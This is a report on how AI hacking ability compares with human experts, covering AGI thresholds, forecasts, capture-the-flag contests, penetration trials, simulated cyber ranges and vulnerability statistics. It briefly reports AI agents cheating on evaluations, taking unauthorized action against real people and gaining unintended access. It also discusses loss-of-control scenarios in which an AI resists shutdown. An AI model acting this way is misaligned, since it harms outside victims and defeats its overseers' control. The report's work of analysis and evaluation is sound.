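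Astra was the better hacker of the two, so danger did not simply increase with ability. The incident also shows that a capable system can gain access nobody meant to give it. An attacker who obtains a model may deliberately give it as much access as possible, and business incentives for oversight would not prevent that.

### The case for using AGI as a threshold

#### General ability as a warning

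Krakovna's essay contains one of the better arguments for watching general ability. She accepts that dangerous abilities can develop separately but expects them to develop together. Planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception probably all improve as developers build larger systems. A reader commenting on the essay suggested how this might happen. A program learning chess might learn to deceive its opponent with feints because feints help it win. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two studies that found that many AI abilities correlate highly with the computing power used in a model's initial training.

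If dangerous abilities do emerge together, using one general measure would take much less work than testing for every threat separately, and it could help evaluators notice dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Krakauer's data suggested a strong common factor, but a correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about any particular ability. If general scores and hacking skill had a correlation of 0.8, knowing a model's general score would reduce the typical error in predicting its hacking skill by only 40%, because √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

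Even a perfect correlation between general ability and dangerous ability would not make human level the right threshold. Suppose a general score of 100 meant parity with people, and a model scoring 60 could always break into well-defended networks. The planner should act before models reached 60. The correlation argument supports using a general score as an early warning, but the warning level should come from evidence about harm.

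#### Threats that nobody listed

A list of dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers its writers thought of, so a very capable general system might cause harm in a way that nobody has a test for. Some dangers may also depend on generality itself. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first large-scale risks will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere, but it accepts that some risks, such as losing control of AI, depend on AGI.

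Even loss of control may not require a system that matches humans at everything. To resist its operators, a system would need to plan, keep track of its aims between sessions and have some way of acting on the world. Software around the model can supply some of the memory, and the ability to carry out cyberattacks could give the system leverage over people. A system might have all of this and still be unable to do many human jobs.

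An AGI threshold also cannot protect against an unlisted threat that arrives before AGI. A better response is to revise the list regularly, let testers look for harmful uses without a fixed script, and require a broad review whenever scores on general capability tests rise sharply. That review could happen long before AI reaches human-level performance.

Self-improvement is one capability that needs its own warning. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be able to speed up its own development without limit, but they think early warning is important in case they are wrong. They add that definitions of AGI do not provide it, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself in this way, or be close to doing so without being AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise define AGI separately from "recursive AI," which can do all of AI research and development by itself.

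#### A concept for planning

Governments also need a way to prepare for a future with far more capable AI before they know its details. Mitre's testimony sets out five national security problems that AGI might create. They do not all depend on human-level generality:

| Problem | Mitre's example | Is full human-level generality needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A first cyber strike that leaves the enemy unable to strike back by the same means | No, one exceptional ability could be enough |
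| Systemic shifts | Militaries adopt AI widely, which changes the balance between hiding forces and finding them | Probably not, though broad ability would increase the effect |
| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" explains how to make dangerous weapons or malware | No, though the person may still need practical skill |
| Artificial entities | A system escapes onto the internet, acts for itself and resists being turned off | Uncertain |
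| Instability | Countries race for AGI, and a mistaken belief about a rival leads to conflict | No, the belief could be enough |

The last problem gives security planners a reason to follow claims about AGI even if they consider the term meaningless. Mitre warned that what countries believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology. If a company says it has built AGI, a rival government might respond without knowing what the system can do.

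Mitre recommended that the government make sure its national security staff understand the technology, let them experiment with military uses, and plan for events such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. RAND has also been running Day After AGI exercises, which simulate a meeting of senior US national security officials who must recommend a response.

AGI works reasonably well for scenario planning because a scenario does not need an exact boundary. Officials can rehearse for a flood without agreeing on the river level that requires an evacuation, but they have to decide on that level before they can order one. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the AGI threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable," which would make it unusable as a trigger for action.

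Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. Everyone could tell that a bomb had exploded, and its effects were immediate. AGI has no comparable event, and they conclude that people will be able to identify it meaningfully only after seeing its effects. They also say that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. That is too strong as a guide to policy, since a specific threshold can still require action. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of its hacking ability.

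Treating AGI as the trigger for protective measures can also make people complacent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* tied the need for such measures to progress toward AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and judged that companies were not very close to building AI that could threaten humanity. Its reasoning was about human survival, but a government that applied it to cyberattacks would have been unprepared for the models of 2026.

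### AGI forecasts and the cyber threshold

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has separate questions about "weakly general" and "general" AI. Its median forecasts can be compared with the dates on which OpenAI decided that its models had reached the two highest levels of cyber capability in its policy:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI first treats a model as High in cyber capability | February 2026 |
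| OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold | September 1, 2026 |
| Median forecast for weakly general AI | September 3, 2027 |
| Median forecast for general AI | November 8, 2030 |

The Critical finding came a year before the median forecast date for weakly general AI and more than four years before the median for general AI, so a planner who had waited for either milestone would have acted too late.

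The comparison is imperfect because it sets two events against two very uncertain predictions. Metaculus's range for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Someone who agrees with Greg Brockman that Astra is AGI would also say that AGI and the Critical threshold arrived together. Even on that view, a model had reached the High level about seven months earlier.

The definitions behind the Metaculus questions were not written with security in mind, and the one for weakly general AI does not test whether a system could break into a network. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, weakly general AI must be able to do tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. It must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single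 system must have all the required skills and be able to explain how it works.

The forecast dates have also moved a great deal. In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in 2050. By about 2022 they expected it in October 2042, and by 2023 in January 2026. That month passed without the system they had predicted. The forecast later moved to June 2028, and then to September 2027.

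Specialist forecasts have been unstable too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They later revised this to about 75%.

By November, the project thought AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

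The new estimate changed their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher," by which they roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

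These revisions make it unwise to base a multi-year security program on one forecast date, though they don't necessarily reflect poor forecasting, since people should change their minds when they learn something important. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's report. The researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many skeptics remained. These predictions concern different events, so averaging their dates would not give a useful estimate of when a threat will arrive.

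Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When AI was far from meeting any definition of AGI, the term pointed in a useful direction and the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Now that AI is much closer, it could meet some definitions long before others because its abilities are uneven. Toner recommends naming the specific milestone expected to change things, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

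### What forecasts can tell a security planner

Forecasts of general progress can still help planners set budgets and decide how quickly to prepare. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* predicted that losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. That difference is large, but losses recorded by the FBI already grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. At that rate, losses would grow by 52% in less than two years anyway. A planner should therefore prepare for much higher losses whether AI progresses quickly or slowly.

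A sudden change in AGI forecasts is also a good reason to check whether protections will be ready in time. For example, an electricity company that needs three years to replace vulnerable equipment should start before forecasters agree on what AGI means.

Short-range forecasts of specific results are easier to check and to act on. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined predictions in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. That is only one year of evidence, and predicting a benchmark score is easier than predicting harm.

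Forecasters can also predict a security threshold directly. In Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, they predicted whether OpenAI would report a system with at least Medium cyber risk, before safeguards, by the end of 2025, which it did. The answer depended partly on what the company decided to report, so a question about a test that outsiders could run would be better. Only eight people answered the OpenAI question, compared with about 1,800 for the question about weakly general AI.

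## How AI systems compare with human hackers in controlled tests

Researchers can compare AI systems with human hackers by entering them in existing hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), each challenge hides a string of text called a flag, and a team scores by getting past whatever protects it. In March 2025, the best AI agents finished in roughly the top 5% of one public contest and the top 10% of another. By May 2026, one model could take over a simulated company network in most of its attempts, a job that would take a specialist an estimated 20 hours. But few of the tests included active defenders, and most of the human participants were students, hobbyists or professionals working alone for a day or two.

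### Hacking competitions

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes AI vs. Humans, a 48-hour contest that Palisade Research ran with the contest company Hack The Box. The 403 registered teams, nearly all of them human, had 20 challenges to solve, all involving either cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AI teams competed for a prize pool of $7,500.

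The best AI agent solved 19 challenges and came 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams. However, 245 of those teams solved nothing, and some may never have tried. Among the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge, 20th place is in the top 13%. The ARC-AGI-3 and METR baselines, by contrast, leave out people who failed.

Petrov and Volkov picked challenges that they expected AI to solve about half the time, yet four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20. The winning agent's developers spent about 500 hours on it. An ordinary copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, finished one place behind it, using little more than a prompt about solving such challenges.

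The contest was too easy to separate the top teams by skill, so their order depended on speed. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the winning agent was sixth overall after three hours, when its developers paused it, and had fallen to 20th by the end. Some human teams were as fast as the agents, and their members attributed their speed to years of experience in professional contests.

Black Hat MEA's *Attackers don't need AGI* says the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, placing it in the top 5% of more than 400 teams. This seems to combine two results. The placing matches AI vs. Humans, but the 77% may come from a different competition, because the best agents in AI vs. Humans scored 95% and 77% of its 20 challenges is not a whole number. Those challenges were puzzles, so the top-5% placing is not evidence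 about finding flaws in real software.

A week later, two AI teams entered four agents in Cyber Apocalypse, which had 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. The best agent solved 20 challenges and placed 859th. The Claude Code agent, which had placed 21st in the earlier contest, placed 2,496th. About two-thirds of the new challenges required contact with other machines, and Palisade had not built its test setup for such challenges.

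A low score can come from the setup instead of the model, as with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Petrov and Volkov also cite a Meta test that first found a 5% success rate on one type of software flaw. Google's Project Zero team later reached 100% with simple changes to the software around the model.

People now enter hacking contests with AI help, so their scores don't measure human skill alone. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues studied a 24-hour university contest with 95 participants and 17 new challenges. They gave 41 of the participants an AI assistant. They also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same challenges without human help. The best combination earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96 in model fees.

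Tang and colleagues found that people were often the weak point in the human teams because they gave the AI assistant poor instructions or too little context. The autonomous agents avoided this problem by writing their own instructions. This is good evidence that an agent can outperform students who have AI help. It is weaker evidence about experts, because 34 of the 41 people studied were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. The second-place result is also the best of 12 tries.

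RAND compared people and agents by keeping the challenges fixed while the AI improved. In its first study, people with chatbots from August 2025 had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two 2026 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

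Between the two studies, the models improved and RAND replaced a person consulting a chatbot with an agent that could act on its own, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. In at least one case, an agent also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. Evaluators need to reset the target between runs for a fair comparison.

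### Trials beside professional testers

Organizations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. Unlike contestants, whose challenges are designed to have a solution, these testers cannot be sure that there is a way in. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

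Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. Lin and colleagues built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs a changing set of helper agents. They ran it for 16 hours but counted only its results from the first ten. Participants earned points for the technical difficulty and severity of each flaw, and earned fewer if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

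| Place | Participant | Valid findings | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third professional | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
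| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS would have come second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or number of valid findings, so its high rank does not depend much on the scoring formula. The professional who came first would have come fourth on severity alone, so that rank depends more on the formula.

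Lin and colleagues report that the version of ARTEMIS that came second beat nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. A different version cost $18 an hour, but it came seventh and beat only five of the ten.

The cheaper version could still be better value. At those rates, ten hours of its work cost about $30 per valid finding, compared with $66 for the stronger version and $87 for the average professional. These figures exclude the cost of checking false reports, which made up 45% of the cheaper version's submissions, while most of the professionals submitted none.

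The agents and the professionals missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to operate. ARTEMIS, which works by typing commands, got into an older server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers would not load it. ARTEMIS could investigate up to eight leads at once, but it tended to report a finding and move on when a good tester would have looked deeper. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it mainly had trouble recognizing promising places to look.

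The trial also showed that ordinary benchmarks can miss differences that appear on a live network. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level contests, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 came seventh in ARTEMIS and last in CyAgent.

Ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Most penetration tests also last one to two weeks, which would give people more time to use what they had learned about the network. And the university's technical staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial does not show that the agent could have avoided being caught. It does show that an agent built on models from 2025 could search a real network about as well as a good professional.

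### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Attacking a live network can damage it, so researchers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

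AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected users. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI later published higher figures for both models in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, after testing a newer version of Mythos Preview.

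| Model and report | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time, so the improvement from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. The result on Cooling Tower is more convincing, because no model had completed that range before.

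In a long attack, small changes in reliability at each step also produce large changes in the rate of complete takeovers. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish the attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish it 60% of the time.

AISI also sets models shorter tasks that test one skill at a time. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of them on average and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, according to Digital Watch, although AISI's own first report put Mythos Preview at 73%. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish one task that might take a specialist 12 hours.

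These comparisons include little measured data on human performance. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, not the measured time of a group of specialists. For its shorter tasks, AISI timed people on just over a third and used expert estimates for the rest.

The Last Ones is also easier than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

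### Time horizons on cyber tasks

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is a large gain, but a government official would learn more from a finding that a model could usually finish work that takes a professional half a day.

Time horizons provide that kind of comparison, and they put models from different years on one scale so that researchers can estimate a trend. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later measured horizons using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers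 find*. By early 2026, the best models had reached 3.2 hours, which Lyptus calls "roughly half a working day of professional offensive security work" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*).

| Study | Models | Source of the human times | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | March 2025 | Median contest participant | 50% | About 1 hour |
| Peters | Mid-2025 | Estimates, many made with AI help | 50% | 6 minutes |
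| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Timed experts and expert estimates | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Lyptus Research | Early 2026 | Ten professionals | 50% | 3.2 hours |

The first two rows differ by a factor of ten, although the models were a few months apart. The studies used different tasks and people. Hack The Box measures the time from when the median participant first opens a challenge to when they submit the answer, which may include breaks and work on other challenges. Peters gave each model a single attempt. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, later acknowledged that the human times had relied heavily on AI assistance rather than measurements of professionals. If horizons double every five months, as Peters estimated, a tenfold difference equals about 17 months of progress.

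The amount of computing a model may use matters nearly as much. Evaluators limit it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens per task, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so raising the limit had about the same effect as ten months of progress. An attacker can get the same gain immediately by paying for more tokens.

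Projections can fail quickly, as AISI found. In November 2025, it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the faster rate would give a horizon of only about 40 minutes half a year later. Mythos Preview instead completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take people 8 to 12 hours, every time.

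At that point the tests could no longer measure the best models properly. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task, and without this limit the success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare because someone has to time skilled people working on them for days. AISI had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

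Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined several cyber benchmarks into one index to check whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. On this index, the released version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anyone relying on the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of skill in about November 2026 instead of April.

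Comparable tests can also show defenders how soon a restricted model's abilities will spread. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot limit who uses it. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

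### The AI 2027 forecast for Cybench

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, made predictions about hacking that compare AI with human teams. Human teams had solved all 40 Cybench challenges in the original contests. The fastest team took two minutes on the easiest one and 25 hours on the hardest. Dean also defined a "hacking horizon," the length of task that a top five-person professional team could complete and that an AI could complete half the time. The predictions were for the best model inside the leading US company:

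| | December 2024 (estimate) | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |

Dean's Cybench forecast for 2025 could have been right, even though the best score that Lin and colleagues listed that December was 55%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was a public model, and Dean was predicting the performance of internal models, with up to ten attempts at each challenge and a budget equal to what people would cost. A model that solved 55% of the challenges on the first attempt would reach 80% if nine more attempts solved just over half of the rest.

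The evidence for 2026 is indirect but favors Dean. RAND's agents solved every challenge they attempted, and Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks. An AI system will likely score at or near 100% on Cybench by December 2026, although the fastest human team took about twice as long on the hardest Cybench challenge as an expert takes on AISI's longest task.

The forecast for the hacking horizon is harder to judge. Five people working for 50 minutes put in about 4 hours of labor, and five people working for 5 hours put in 25. If the horizon grows steadily between the two forecasts, it reaches 5.6 hours of labor in February 2026. Lyptus measured 3.1 or 10.5 hours for a model from about that date, depending on the token limit, so the forecast seems about right.

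However, Dean was predicting performance on ordinary hacking work, not on contest problems. Contest organizers choose problems that have solutions, while a real team might try about five approaches before one works, so Dean assumed that a typical real task would take five times as long as a contest problem. If the Lyptus tasks need the same adjustment, the measured horizons shrink to between 0.6 and 2.1 hours and the forecast looks too fast. That conclusion depends on the factor of five, which Dean did not measure.

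### Missing defenders and missing attackers

Newer cyber ranges have exposed weaknesses in AI systems that contests could not. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six leading systems against defenses that included honeypots, decoys that alert defenders when touched. The systems completed a fair number of the attacks, but they triggered honeypots, left signs that could alert defenders, and often failed at the steps after the first break-in. Their results also varied between runs.

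*RangeFactory* (2026) partly addresses saturation. Its software automatically combines known flaws into larger networks, where an attacker has to use each captured machine to reach the next. It produced 1,148 test networks with 287 different attack paths. Leading agents were much better at the early steps than at continuing through a network. Automatic construction makes it easier to keep tests difficult as models improve, but someone would still have to time people on the new networks to provide a human baseline.

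Testing without active defenders probably helps the model more than the human. A professional who expects to be watched works slowly and quietly, while a model that isn't penalized for setting off alarms can try everything. Sperisen and colleagues and AISI both call for tests with active defenders, but RAND warns that such tests cost much more and that their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

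Models may also break test rules that people follow. The professionals in the ARTEMIS trial agreed to stay within limits, and all of them did. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In October, it published an investigation of why Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, had behaved this way. When a model cheats, its score depends on how evaluators count those runs, as in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

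The strongest human attackers are organizations. RAND sorts attackers into five levels, and Dean lists the typical resources of each. Amateurs at the first level have up to $1,000 and several days. Individual professionals and capable groups at the second level have up to $10,000 and several weeks. A state-backed operation at the fourth level has about 100 people, $10 million and a year. A leading state at the fifth level can devote about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion to one target over several years.

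At $60 an hour, a penetration tester costs $600 for ten hours and $1,200 for the 20 hours that AISI estimates for The Last Ones. The human work in these comparisons is therefore on the scale of RAND's first two levels, even when the people are highly skilled. None of the tests compared a model with 100 people who had a year to study one target. Such a test would be very hard to arrange, because the people who do this work for governments rarely enter public contests or volunteer for studies.

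## Whether beating experts on a test predicts real harm

A model that outperforms professional hackers on a test does no damage until someone uses its skill against a real target. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that many researchers treat a completed hacking task as direct evidence of risk. They wrote the paper at Cisco, which sells networking and security products.

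### What a test leaves out

Risk assessment usually involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A hacking benchmark identifies a hazard, such as an attack a model can carry out, and measures how reliably the model can do it. How often real attacks occur also depends on whether attackers adopt the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the model makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many more people can attempt an attack.

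If an AI tool doubles a criminal's success rate but only one criminal in 20 adopts it, total successes rise by 5%, assuming they all make the same number of attempts. The tool also adds little if a free program already does the same job, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluators to measure what attackers can do without AI.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models seemed ideal for phishing because they write fluently and cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free web domain program.

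Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, testing how convincingly a model writes emails measures the wrong skill. The evidence is inconclusive because criminals may have been slow to adopt the models, and a count of attacks would miss an increase in the amount stolen per attack.

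Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chat assistant. Three models from 2024 or earlier answered at least 90% of them without refusing, and got between 33% and 55% right. They judged the risk moderate, because users still needed technical knowledge and the answers mostly sped up familiar techniques. The models might look more dangerous from their scores alone.

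That judgment is now out of date, even by their own criteria. RAND's agents were cheap and required almost no security knowledge from their users, and ARTEMIS could pursue several leads at once, so cost, skill and scale all favor adoption much more than they did in 2024. Avoiding detection is the exception, since the agents in AgentCyberRange kept setting off decoys.

### Recorded and exploited flaws

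If AI is better at finding software flaws, more of them should appear in public records. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog assigns a number to each publicly recorded flaw. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

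The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%. This sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the total multiplied by that share:

48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 674

100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,403

The total number of flaws has doubled while the share exploited has held steady, so twice as many are exploited. The share would have had to fall to 0.67% for the number exploited to stay at 674.

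The steady share also suggests that attackers' capacity grew along with the number of published flaws, though it doesn't prove that AI was the reason. If attackers could only handle a fixed number of flaws, the share would have fallen by about half.

Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from Cisco's threat research unit showing that recorded flaws rose 105% from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. On those figures, the share of recorded flaws that were exploited fell by about a third.

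Google uses a much narrower count. It found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about 67% in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is an unreliable measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately omits this figure. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so part of the growth in the total comes from changes in how flaws are recorded. If so, the number of real flaws grew more slowly than the catalog, and a steady share would mean that attackers were using a growing proportion of real flaws. The scoreboard also dates an exploited flaw from when a catalog first listed it, which may be well after the attacks began.

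These figures partly support Lukošiūtė and Swanda. By two of the three counts, discovery grew faster than exploitation, so greater skill at finding flaws did not lead to a proportional rise in attacks. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But developers had restricted access to some of the best hacking models, so a low rate of exploitation in 2026 is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could run them.

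### The backlog of repairs

The danger from a recorded software flaw comes from the delay between its discovery and its repair. The flaw was already in the software, and recording it helps someone fix it.

A patch can even help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals the flaw that was fixed. Google's researchers told Greig that hackers were getting better at using AI to scan patches. The researchers attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 to fast attacks on selected high-risk flaws, not to a large number of new zero-days.

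The best public record of AI discovery and repair comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organizations access to its models to find flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes the project using the ledger of November 2, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives this breakdown:

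| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings, most of them not in the ledger | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those, duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those, withdrawn | 419 |
| Of those, not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Of those, reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those, marked fixed | 217 |

On these numbers, maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software, often as unpaid volunteers) had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that this is too low. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched, but the ledger lists only 217 of those as "fixed". Counting all 629 brings the rate to about 12%. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

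Even with 12% fixed, most of the reported flaws remained open. AI had sped up the search for flaws, but people still had to check each report, then write and test a fix. Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the pace.

Many of the findings may not matter, however. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and Anthropic reports that 94.2% of those were genuine. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 whose status has been published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were awaiting assessment. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. At the 1.4% rate for CVEs in general, they would have exploited about six. But some of the 442 were recent, so attackers had had little time to use them.

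### How much of an attack AI has done

In the earliest documented cases, AI did small parts of the work, while people chose the targets and ran the attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite evidence from Check Point Research in January 2025 that ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, were using language models to write code. AI companies reported that attackers used chat assistants to research victims, fix faulty programs and write simple scripts. These attackers included the skilled and persistent groups that often work for governments.

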